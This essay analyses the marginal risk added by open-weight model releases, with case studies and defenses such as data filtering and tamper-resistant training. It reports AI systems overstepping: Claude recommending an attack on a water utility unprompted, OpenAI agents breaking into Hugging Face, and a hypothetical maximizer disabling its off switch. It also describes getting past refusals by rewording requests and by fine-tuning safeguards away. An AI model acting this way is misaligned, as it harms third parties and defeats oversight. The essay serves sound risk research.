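GLM-5.3 can build a working attack on Firefox, but that doesn't show how much more dangerous its release made the world. Someone who uses it to summon Orrin might have managed the same sabotage with another tool. The risk that a release adds, beyond what people could already do, is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = P(harm if the weights are released) − P(harm if they are not)

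The second probability is harder to estimate because it depends on what people would do without the model. Suppose a new open-weight model gives Orrin's summoner a 12% chance of wrecking the rival's pumps. How much risk the release adds depends heavily on the summoner's chance of wrecking them without it.

| What the summoner would otherwise use | Chance of success without the release | Added by the release |
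|---|---|---|
| Web search and their own skill | 2% | 10 points |
| The best earlier open-weight model | 9% | 3 points |
| A closed model that they trick into helping | 10% | 2 points |

The risk added by an open release should be measured against what the summoner would have used without it. A release adds little for someone who is good at tricking closed models, and a lot for someone who didn't know about the earlier free models and would have given up after a refusal. The added risk should also be estimated separately for each kind of harm, because a rise of one percentage point in the chance of a pandemic matters far more than a rise of ten in the chance of a stopped pump.

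### A framework from 2024

The approach comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted people who warn about open models to compare them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. For each kind of misuse, they propose six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
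2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may have been right about the dangers, but on their own they didn't show that open models increased them. For instance, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet.

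Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models to do it. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could now tune an open image model to depict a particular victim and pass the model on to others with no skill. Many of these models ran on a laptop or a phone.

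Their verdict on hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defense. The second assumption looks weaker now that GLM-5.3 can turn a published security fix into an attack before users receive the fix. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that in 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency also concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved.

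The framework can't be used on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't include a way to weigh the benefits against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing and could retrain the model, but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

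They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles, with a browser and a command line.

The closed-model baseline was OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the closed model. These tests also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen.

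The biology version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. The hacking version gained almost nothing from its extra training and stayed behind o3. In simulated attacks on networks, every model failed completely without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

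Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. They probably overstated its lead over rival open-weight models, because they hadn't given those models the same harmful training. But an attacker with more data or a better harness might have drawn more harmful capability from gpt-oss than they did, which would make their estimate too low.

The result also dates from August 2025. A year later, free models could do things that none of the models in OpenAI's test could do. Kimi K3 finished a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox. The simulations differ, so these results don't show exactly how much models improved, but o3 is no longer a useful stand-in for the best closed model.

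The open-weight baseline has risen too. A new model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would add almost no risk by the standard OpenAI used, yet it would be far more dangerous than gpt-oss.

### Five small steps

Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a country's water supply is 1% a year, and five open releases each raise it by two percentage points.

| | Before | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Release 5 |
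|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Added over the last release | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each developer compares its model with the one before and truthfully reports a rise of two points. A regulator that allows anything below three points would approve all five releases, and the risk would have risen by ten. In symbols, with P₀ as the risk before any release:

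(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P₅ − P₄) = P₅ − P₀

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written with experts from 30 countries, calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Developers of open-weight models accept the objection too. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff helped to write, advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each new model.

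A regulator could measure every release against a fixed date instead, but then it would blame open models for changes they didn't cause. Suppose that without any open releases, the yearly risk would still have risen from 1% to 7%, because criminals would have tricked better and better closed models. The five releases together would then have added only four of the ten percentage points that the regulator would blame on them.

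The arithmetic also fails when several companies could release similar models. If two publish equally capable models on the same day, each can correctly claim that holding back alone would have changed nothing, although together they may have added two points to the risk. A company may also argue that a rival would have published something as good within three months. If so, its own release adds only three months of extra risk, but those months could matter a lot if defenders would have used them to repair software.

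These complications are one reason the size of the added risk is still disputed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### Lambert's argument and his second thoughts

In April 2026, Nathan Lambert argued against alarm in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, and people were worried about an open-weight model catching up with it. Lambert pointed out that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He expected open-weight models to take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, which he considered a good balance between safety and openness. He also guessed that running a model as large as Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips and cost roughly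 $10,000 a day. On that estimate, the best attackers would get better tools, but most people couldn't afford to use them.

Lambert admitted that he didn't know how much special expertise had gone into Mythos, or how bad the world's software was. He also conceded that hacking might be the danger that makes it "morally grey" to release the weights of models above some level of ability.

Two of Lambert's supporting points were soon outdated. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after the Mythos announcement, and in Anthropic's tests the model produced nearly as many browser exploits as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is also less than a tenth the size of the 8-trillion-parameter model on which he based his cost estimate.

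In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had tested the fears. It had reached the level that alarmed people in April, and its weights had been public for over a month, but he saw little public evidence of much change. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought such a leak would have led to more break-ins, speeding up existing trouble rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

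A run of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people nicknamed "Black October". On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster. He still held that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since someone with a working Firefox exploit also has to get people to visit a page that uses it.

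Lambert raised his estimate of the harm but still expects people to cope, if imperfectly. His October test was too short to give strong evidence either way, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may take months to notice a break-in. A surge in disclosed flaws doesn't show that attacks have surged, since defenders who search their own software with AI also disclose flaws. Lambert takes reports that security teams are strained as a sign that the system is working.

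### A release that nobody can undo

Anthropic is more worried. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" the hacking ability available to malicious people. Trusted defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. AISI estimates that such a head start lasts about four to seven months.

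Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back. Kapoor and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both accept this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can remove their copies, which deters many casual users, but that determined people can find the model elsewhere or keep their own copy.

Irreversibility matters because estimates of marginal risk can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer thinks its model will add two points of risk a year, with a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 20. The average added risk is

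0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points

in the first year, whether the model is open or closed. If the model is closed and the bad case turns out to be true, the developer can withdraw it, and the average for later years falls to 1.8 points. If the weights are public, the average stays at 3.8 until society finds better defenses. A developer that looks only at its best guess of two points would miss this difference.

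According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai took the precaution of having vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before publishing the weights. Such testing can correct a bad estimate of the risk while the developer can still withhold the weights.

### Which attacks have involved open models?

Open models are clearly linked to sexual images of real people, and Kapoor and colleagues cite several cases with identifiable harm. For hacking, most of the evidence about GLM-5.3 comes from tests, and one of the best-documented crimes of 2026 involved closed models.

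*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security researchers at OALABS who studied his files did not consider him an expert. He often gave only a vague instruction, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploit and collected the data. He told the models he was running an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and got what he wanted.

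Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. If so, it would barely improve his chances of success, because the closed models had done little to stop him. He is the summoner in the bottom row of the first table.

Joshua Saxe, the former Meta security researcher, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that most attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams can watch and block them there. He also thinks that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants with traditional methods. If he is right, an open model would add most for people who lack those skills but worry about being watched, and least for the best attackers.

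None of the Black October incidents that Lambert mentions is evidence against open models in particular. The two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell were discovered after researchers audited the programming language with OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

The public record may undercount the misuse of open models, though, because their developers have no logs to search for crimes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, wrote that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. The Ethiopian case suggests a fairer way to compare open and closed models, because OALABS learned of it from files on a computer the hacker had taken over, and such files could reveal the use of an open model just as easily.

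### Defenders can download them too

Hugging Face urgently needed an open-weight model when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. To analyze the intrusion with AI, it had to give a model the real attack commands. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the closed models' guardrails blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the sequence of the attack and identified which credentials it had touched. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days, and none of its sensitive data had to leave the company.

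The marginal risk formula already accounts for defensive uses like this, because the probability of harm after a release depends partly on what defenders do with the model. A release that helps defenders more than attackers therefore has a negative marginal risk. Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage because there are more of them, they have more computing power, and they can test their software before they publish it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated.

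The benefit also depends on what else defenders could use. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 because the closed models refused to help. If the closed models' developers had given Hugging Face an exemption as a trusted investigator, GLM-5.2 would have added mainly privacy and a lower price. Defenders also have to act on what they find, and their fixes take time to reach users.

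Saxe titled his piece *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, but he also argues for more open releases from American companies. These positions are consistent because, if attackers already have a dangerous free model that nobody can take away, withholding similar tools from defenders does not stop the attackers.

### Does a maximizer change the calculation?

A maximizer character seems to add little to the risk of ordinary crime. The hacker in Addis Ababa got all the initiative he needed from Claude without such a character.

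Orrin could add a different kind of risk by carrying on after his summoner wanted him to stop. The main studies of marginal risk leave this out. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover as speculative. Tse and colleagues don't cover loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, but they plan to add it if such evidence appears.

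A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that this is a serious gap. Even if Anthropic could control Claude perfectly, other people could still run powerful open models with few or no controls. The post offers an argument rather than evidence, so it doesn't refute Tse and colleagues, but there is a simple reason to expect open and closed models to differ here.

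Somebody who tricks a closed model can use it only until the company notices. Suppose the company has a 20% chance each week of detecting the misuse and closing the account. A crime that takes one week gets through 80% of the time, so the tricked model is almost as useful as one on a private server. A project that takes 26 weeks gets through with probability

0.8²⁶ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. The summoner could improve those odds by opening new accounts and giving each one Orrin's log so far. But on a private server no AI company can end the run at all, although the police might, or a victim who traces the attack.

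The usual argument is that an open release adds little risk because people can trick closed models. This argument is therefore strongest for quick crimes. It is much weaker for a maximizer that has to keep working for months, because a closed model has an off switch that neither Orrin nor his summoner controls. Current models are bad at such long projects, so the extra risk from this source is probably small today. It would grow as open-weight models got better at them, even if closed models improved just as much.

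Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, doubts that open models will matter much even then. In a reply quoted in the forum post, he expects far more capable closed systems to discover and stop, for instance, a terrorist group using an open model to build a bioweapon. The post objects that this would require worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders want and no country could impose alone. If Kokotajlo is right, an Orrin on a private server would be badly outmatched, but only if the closed models are far ahead by then and somebody is using them to look for him.

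## What does refusal in closed models still prevent?

When a closed model refuses to play Orrin, he ends up on a private server only if his summoner takes the trouble to set one up. Some people will give up instead, and others will switch to a free model and find that it does the job less well. Refusal prevents some harm in both cases:

harm prevented = refused attempts × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *d*]

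Here *s* is again the share of refused people who switch, and *d* is the effectiveness they lose by switching. This is the earlier formula with *d* in place of 1 − *r*.

In an invented example, a closed model refuses 1,000 equally harmful attempts, with *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.3. Attackers abandon 400 attempts and continue the other 600 with 30% less effect. That reduction is equivalent to preventing another 180 attempts, so refusal prevents the equivalent of 580 in total. A *d* of 0.3 is roughly what an attacker would lose on ExploitBench by using GLM-5.3 instead of Mythos 5.

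| Effectiveness lost by switching (*d*) | Attempts prevented if 60% switch | Attempts prevented if 90% switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 700 | 550 |
| 0.3 | 580 | 370 |
| 0.1 | 460 | 190 |
| 0 | 400 | 100 |

As the capability lag shrinks, *d* falls and refusal prevents less. Better free models also give more people a reason to switch, so *s* probably rises. The realistic path through the table is therefore diagonal, from 580 towards 190 or lower.

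The formula also assumes that everyone who doesn't switch gives up, but many people reword the request instead. If 200 of the 400 who stay with the closed model eventually get what they want from it, the total drops from 580 to 380 for a reason unrelated to free models.

### Attackers who stayed

Many attackers kept using closed models when they could have downloaded a free one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign on other people's API keys, the codes that let software use a paid model. In another, a Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

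Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar efforts. One group linked to China tried a script that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them, and another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Some models marketed to criminals are also built on closed models. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent model, relied on commercial services whose refusals they had got around.

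Much of the appeal of closed models to attackers is convenience. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take expertise and computing power. A stolen API key also offers some of the benefits of a private server, since someone else pays for the computing and the activity appears under the key owner's name.

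*Dark AI* (2026), a report by the security company BI.ZONE, covers more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums. Over 77% were about getting past the restrictions in public models, and 22% were about uncensored models. These figures don't quite compare closed models with open ones, because BI.ZONE's public models include DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download. BI.ZONE also tested the most popular uncensored models, and none produced a working attack tool. The best scripts were well designed but crucial parts were broken, so *d* was still large for a novice.

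### Attackers who moved

The clearest case of switching comes from biology. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell it. Claude's refusals annoyed the customers, so the developer made the software send those requests to a competitor's model. A later test of the software was designed to fail if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the replacement had open weights, but the design would work just as well with a model that did. Once somebody has automated the switch, *s* is close to 1, because the customer may never see a refusal.

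Anthropic's classifiers blocked another researcher from using its stronger models to plan experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Rather than leave Claude, the researcher spent weeks with two weaker versions, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help, far less than a newer one could have. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards here, but the case does show refusal pushing someone to a weaker tool.

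People also split the work between models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Banning the consultant stopped further development but didn't shut down the platform, which runs on local models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to refine phishing software intended for DeepSeek.

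The formula doesn't fit this case well, because it treats switching as all or nothing. Orrin's summoner could have a closed model write the innocent-looking parts of the pump software and use a stripped model only for the few steps that the closed one refuses. The summoner would then lose effectiveness only on those steps, so *d* for the whole project could be much smaller than a comparison of the two models suggests.

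Opinion on cybercrime forums seems to be moving towards open models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a lasting shift towards uncensored open-weight models, which are less capable but more predictable and private. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) also found that discussion had turned to offline models, though these were slower, expensive to run and generally of much lower quality. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

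None of this evidence gives a figure for *s*. The companies that publish threat reports can watch only their own users, and *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Forum posts show only what people talk about. Most of the evidence also predates GLM-5.3, the free model that did most to narrow the gap in hacking. My best reading is that *s* was well below 1 for ordinary criminals until the summer of 2026 and has been rising since.

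### Refusal as an alarm

A refusal is more useful when someone at the company investigates it. Anthropic discovered the virologists' platform and the network of relays behind it because a classifier blocked one customer's grant application, which proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days, so the ban itself achieved little, but the investigators now knew what to look for.

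Refusals also keep an attacker exposed for longer. Suppose each refused request has a 5% chance of drawing an investigator's attention. Someone who rewords a request 20 times then gets noticed with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If nobody follows up, the same 20 refusals cost only some typing, as the hacker in Addis Ababa found.

Monitoring can also catch misuse that refusal misses, because a model judges one conversation at a time. An Iranian spyware developer met refusals on nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but had more success by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary companion role-play, and the fraud was obvious only to someone looking across accounts. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic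 sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its private reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character in its reply.

Investigators' findings can help people who have never used the model. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a political operator in Kenya who kept returning after bans. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking over a year, and some of the results went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In June 2026 Saxe argued that a closed provider's logs had been a real deterrent because they could later reveal an attacker's methods and targets, and that GLM-5.2 had removed this deterrent.

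Refusal and monitoring can work against each other. An attacker who gets a blunt refusal learns to go elsewhere, and the company loses evidence of what they are doing. Answering dangerous requests just to keep watching the person would usually be worse, but a company should consider this loss when deciding whether to refuse borderline requests.

### Who else gets refused?

Most people who ask about dangerous subjects have good reasons. Suppose a million people ask for help with exploit code, and one in a thousand means harm. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and only 2% of the legitimate ones turns away 900 attackers and about 20,000 legitimate users. These numbers are invented, but when misuse is rare, most of the people refused will likewise be legitimate users.

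The providers' rules also blocked Hugging Face's staff as they investigated a break-in. The company complained of an asymmetry, because the intruder obeyed no usage policy. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider gives incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. That seems too strong, since forum users quoted by ReliaQuest discuss special access for verified defenders at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company that hasn't enrolled before a break-in may find such a program useless during one. The programs also attract criminals. One seller advertised verified accounts at $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, although ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the accounts were real.

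In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng takes the Hugging Face incident as evidence that open models make people safer. He accepts refusals for clearly criminal requests, but compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends mostly on how someone uses it. Like Weidmann's comparison to a search engine, this one fits Orrin poorly, because a hammer doesn't choose what to do next.

In biology, even a careful reader may be unable to tell good requests from bad ones. One scientist used Claude to catalogue venom molecules and design new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers, but the same catalogue could help someone design paralytics. Anthropic's classifier allowed the work, as it was designed to. The company concluded that a classifier can't allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, and that it should offer its strongest biological abilities only to vetted users.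 That would protect more people from misuse but put scientists without a recognized institution behind them at a disadvantage.

Post-trained models rarely refuse a power-seeking role, so novelists can usually get one to play Orrin. They have more trouble getting convincing detail about how he sabotages the rival's pumps. A novelist who switches to an uncensored model can finish the chapter and harms nobody, but becomes one more user whom no provider can see. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) reports more than 22 million downloads in 30 days of models advertised as having no guardrails. One person can account for many downloads, and nobody knows how many of these users had a harmful purpose.

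### When nobody asked for Orrin

These calculations all concern people who want something the model refuses. Suppose instead that the manager of the salt works asks an ordinary assistant to raise output. After weeks of logs about missed targets, the assistant starts to reason like Orrin and considers disabling the off switch. If it keeps its own character and leaves the switch alone, the manager won't look for a free model to disable it. In the formula, *s* is 0, so the assistant's restraint prevents all of the harm, however good the free models are.

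Open weights don't weaken this reason for training a stable character, because a stripped copy on someone else's server doesn't affect the model the manager is using. The reason applies equally to open-weight models that users leave intact, as a business with no interest in villains would.

Models do slide in this way, as Lu and colleagues and Menon and colleagues found in their tests of drift. In a real attack from early 2026, the attacker was misusing Claude, and Claude added a worse aim of its own. According to ThreatDown, the attacker had no background in industrial control systems and was directing Claude through a broad search for targets in Mexico. Without being asked, Claude found the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, identified it as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it. The attack failed.

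Refusal training can teach a model to decline a list of forbidden requests, but the model can still drift into another character over a long task in which no single request looks forbidden. To prevent that, developers would also have to train and test how the model behaves after weeks of work, under pressure, or when its context already contains someone else's bad decisions.

A model with a stable character can still play a wide range of roles. If it can take up a role and drop it on request, like the post-trained models in Hoscilowicz's tests, it could write Orrin's schemes for a novelist and still decline to send his commands to real pumps. But it would have to tell fiction from action, and the dating apps show that this is hard when the person on the other end doesn't know there is a role.

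Stability also helps only if the character is a good one. OpenAI's agents were still acting as diligent assistants trying to finish a task when they attacked Hugging Face, and making that character more stable might have kept them going for longer. The character that developers make stable has to include stopping when told and leaving other people's systems alone.

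## Which safeguards still work after the weights are public?

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and to stop when told, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them to remove both behaviors. Safeguards that limit what the model knows, or that protect the things it might attack, are harder for a downloader to undo.

Dombrowski and colleagues measure dangerous capability by two factors, knowledge and compliance. Someone with the weights can easily restore compliance, so a safeguard that only lowers compliance adds little after release. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, argues that suppressing knowledge is plausible only where users access the model through interfaces its developer monitors.

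Refusal training makes an obliging villain less likely to appear, but a prompt or an edit can make him likely again. A gap in the model's knowledge limits every character, because the villain, the cold planner and the Assistant all draw on the same knowledge. If the model never learned how to grow a dangerous virus, Orrin can't tell anybody how to do it, even if he wants to.

### Filtering the training data

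In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first filtered out documents on biology that might help with weapons, using software that flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version kept flagged documents that a small classifier judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

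The researchers tested the models on questions about harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and in one question format they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defenses, which developers add after pre-training. Training on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid those earlier defenses but didn't teach the filtered models any of that biology.

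Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, noting that 300 million tokens isn't very much and that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can run thousands. They think the bottleneck is finding good text to train on. The harmless stand-in documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would need experts to decide what belongs in it. A filter would therefore be most effective against a summoner who wants the model to supply the expertise, and least effective against a state weapons program that already employs the experts.

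Filtering pretraining data may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at viral proteins but not at other proteins, and that the effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. These models were trained on protein sequences, so the result may not carry over to models trained on text.

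In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second safeguard to data filtering. They removed medical documents, as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and at intervals trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
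|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression multiplied the training needed to undo the filtering by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, but it also made the model somewhat worse at biology. Even so, the two million tokens needed for the largest model are only about twenty books' worth of text. Filtering alone lasted for just 100,000 tokens here, compared with up to 300 million in the Oxford study, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer hard questions about them.

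### What a filter leaves in

A model can use facts it never learned if somebody supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models also did well on the questions. Orrin can find such passages with a web browser and add them to the prompt himself, so a filter hinders him only where the information is hard to find or hard to use without background knowledge.

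Filtering has also worked unevenly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that it succeeded for entire fields of science but not for niche topics, and that one filter had no useful effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Hacking is the harder case, and freely available models are already dangerous there. Knowing how a program fails helps people repair it as well as attack it, and *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can separate the two uses. If a developer removed everything useful to an attacker, the model would program poorly and few customers would want it.

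According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. Filtering the pre-training text would not have affected that gain. Z.ai could have left out the security exercises, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company wanted a model that finds flaws, and that the model became better at exploiting them than the company intended.

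Filtering would therefore limit the damage Orrin could do, mainly by keeping him from providing biology expertise to someone who lacks it, but it wouldn't stop him from attacking the rival's pumps.

### Could a developer filter out the maximizers?

Developers might filter stories about runaway machines out of the training data, since models may learn to play that character from them. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment gives some support for this, but the filtering changed only the model's default behavior. It may not stop someone who describes the character they want the model to play.

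A description of a maximizer can be very short. The argmax rule fits on one line, and Andon Labs turned models into ruthless vending machine operators by telling them to maximize a bank balance. A model could learn to understand that instruction from chess manuals, economics textbooks and company reports, even if its training data never mentioned paperclip maximizers. To remove the idea of maximizing a quantity from the training data, a developer would have to remove much of what people have written about business, games and engineering.

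O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works on knowledge but not on propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, but a model can show a propensity without having read any particular document. In their tests, models trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content weren't consistently harder to push into such behavior than unfiltered ones. Maximizing looks more like a propensity than like precise knowledge, so filtering may not prevent it.

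Filtering stories about AI could make a summoned maximizer more competent. In the invented example of Orrin's log, suppose a filter removed the ranting villain and the machine that learns its lesson but left the cold planner, which also appears in textbooks. Orrin would disable the off switch in 80% of logs instead of 35%. A real filter would separate these characters much less cleanly, and nobody seems to have tested whether filtering has this effect. The better reason to curate stories about AI is to improve how an assistant behaves when nobody has asked it to play Orrin.

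### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to make a model keep its safeguards when other people modify it, with poor results so far. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given in late 2025, Casper said that the best of these methods usually withstand a few dozen steps of harmful training, or a couple of hundred at most.

Defenses also did poorly in 2026 tests. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked two leading defenses and raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports substantial increases in harmful answers from three more models, one of which had safety training built into its pre-training. These results are consistent with TamperBench, where every defended model failed against at least one method. Kuo and colleagues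 give much the same explanation as EleutherAI, which is that the defenses suppress harmful knowledge without removing it.

In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that someone will remove a model's refusals, so he trained models whose answers to hazardous requests would then look convincing but contain mistakes. Seven of eight models met the targets set in advance. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests had a flaw that would ruin the procedure, and nothing marked which answers were wrong.

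A persistent attacker could still recover correct procedures for about 8% of the test requests with one model and considerably more with some others. The method also assumes that the attacker has no other source for the facts. It suits chemistry, where checking an answer takes materials and weeks of work. It would do much less against a hacker like Orrin, who can run his code and see whether it fails. The police officer who strips a model of its refusal training to simulate a terrorist plot would also get wrong answers.

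Training of this kind might slow a summoner down, by only minutes in the worst cases and perhaps by months if the summoner is misled about chemistry. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing one laborious.

### Keeping part of the model back

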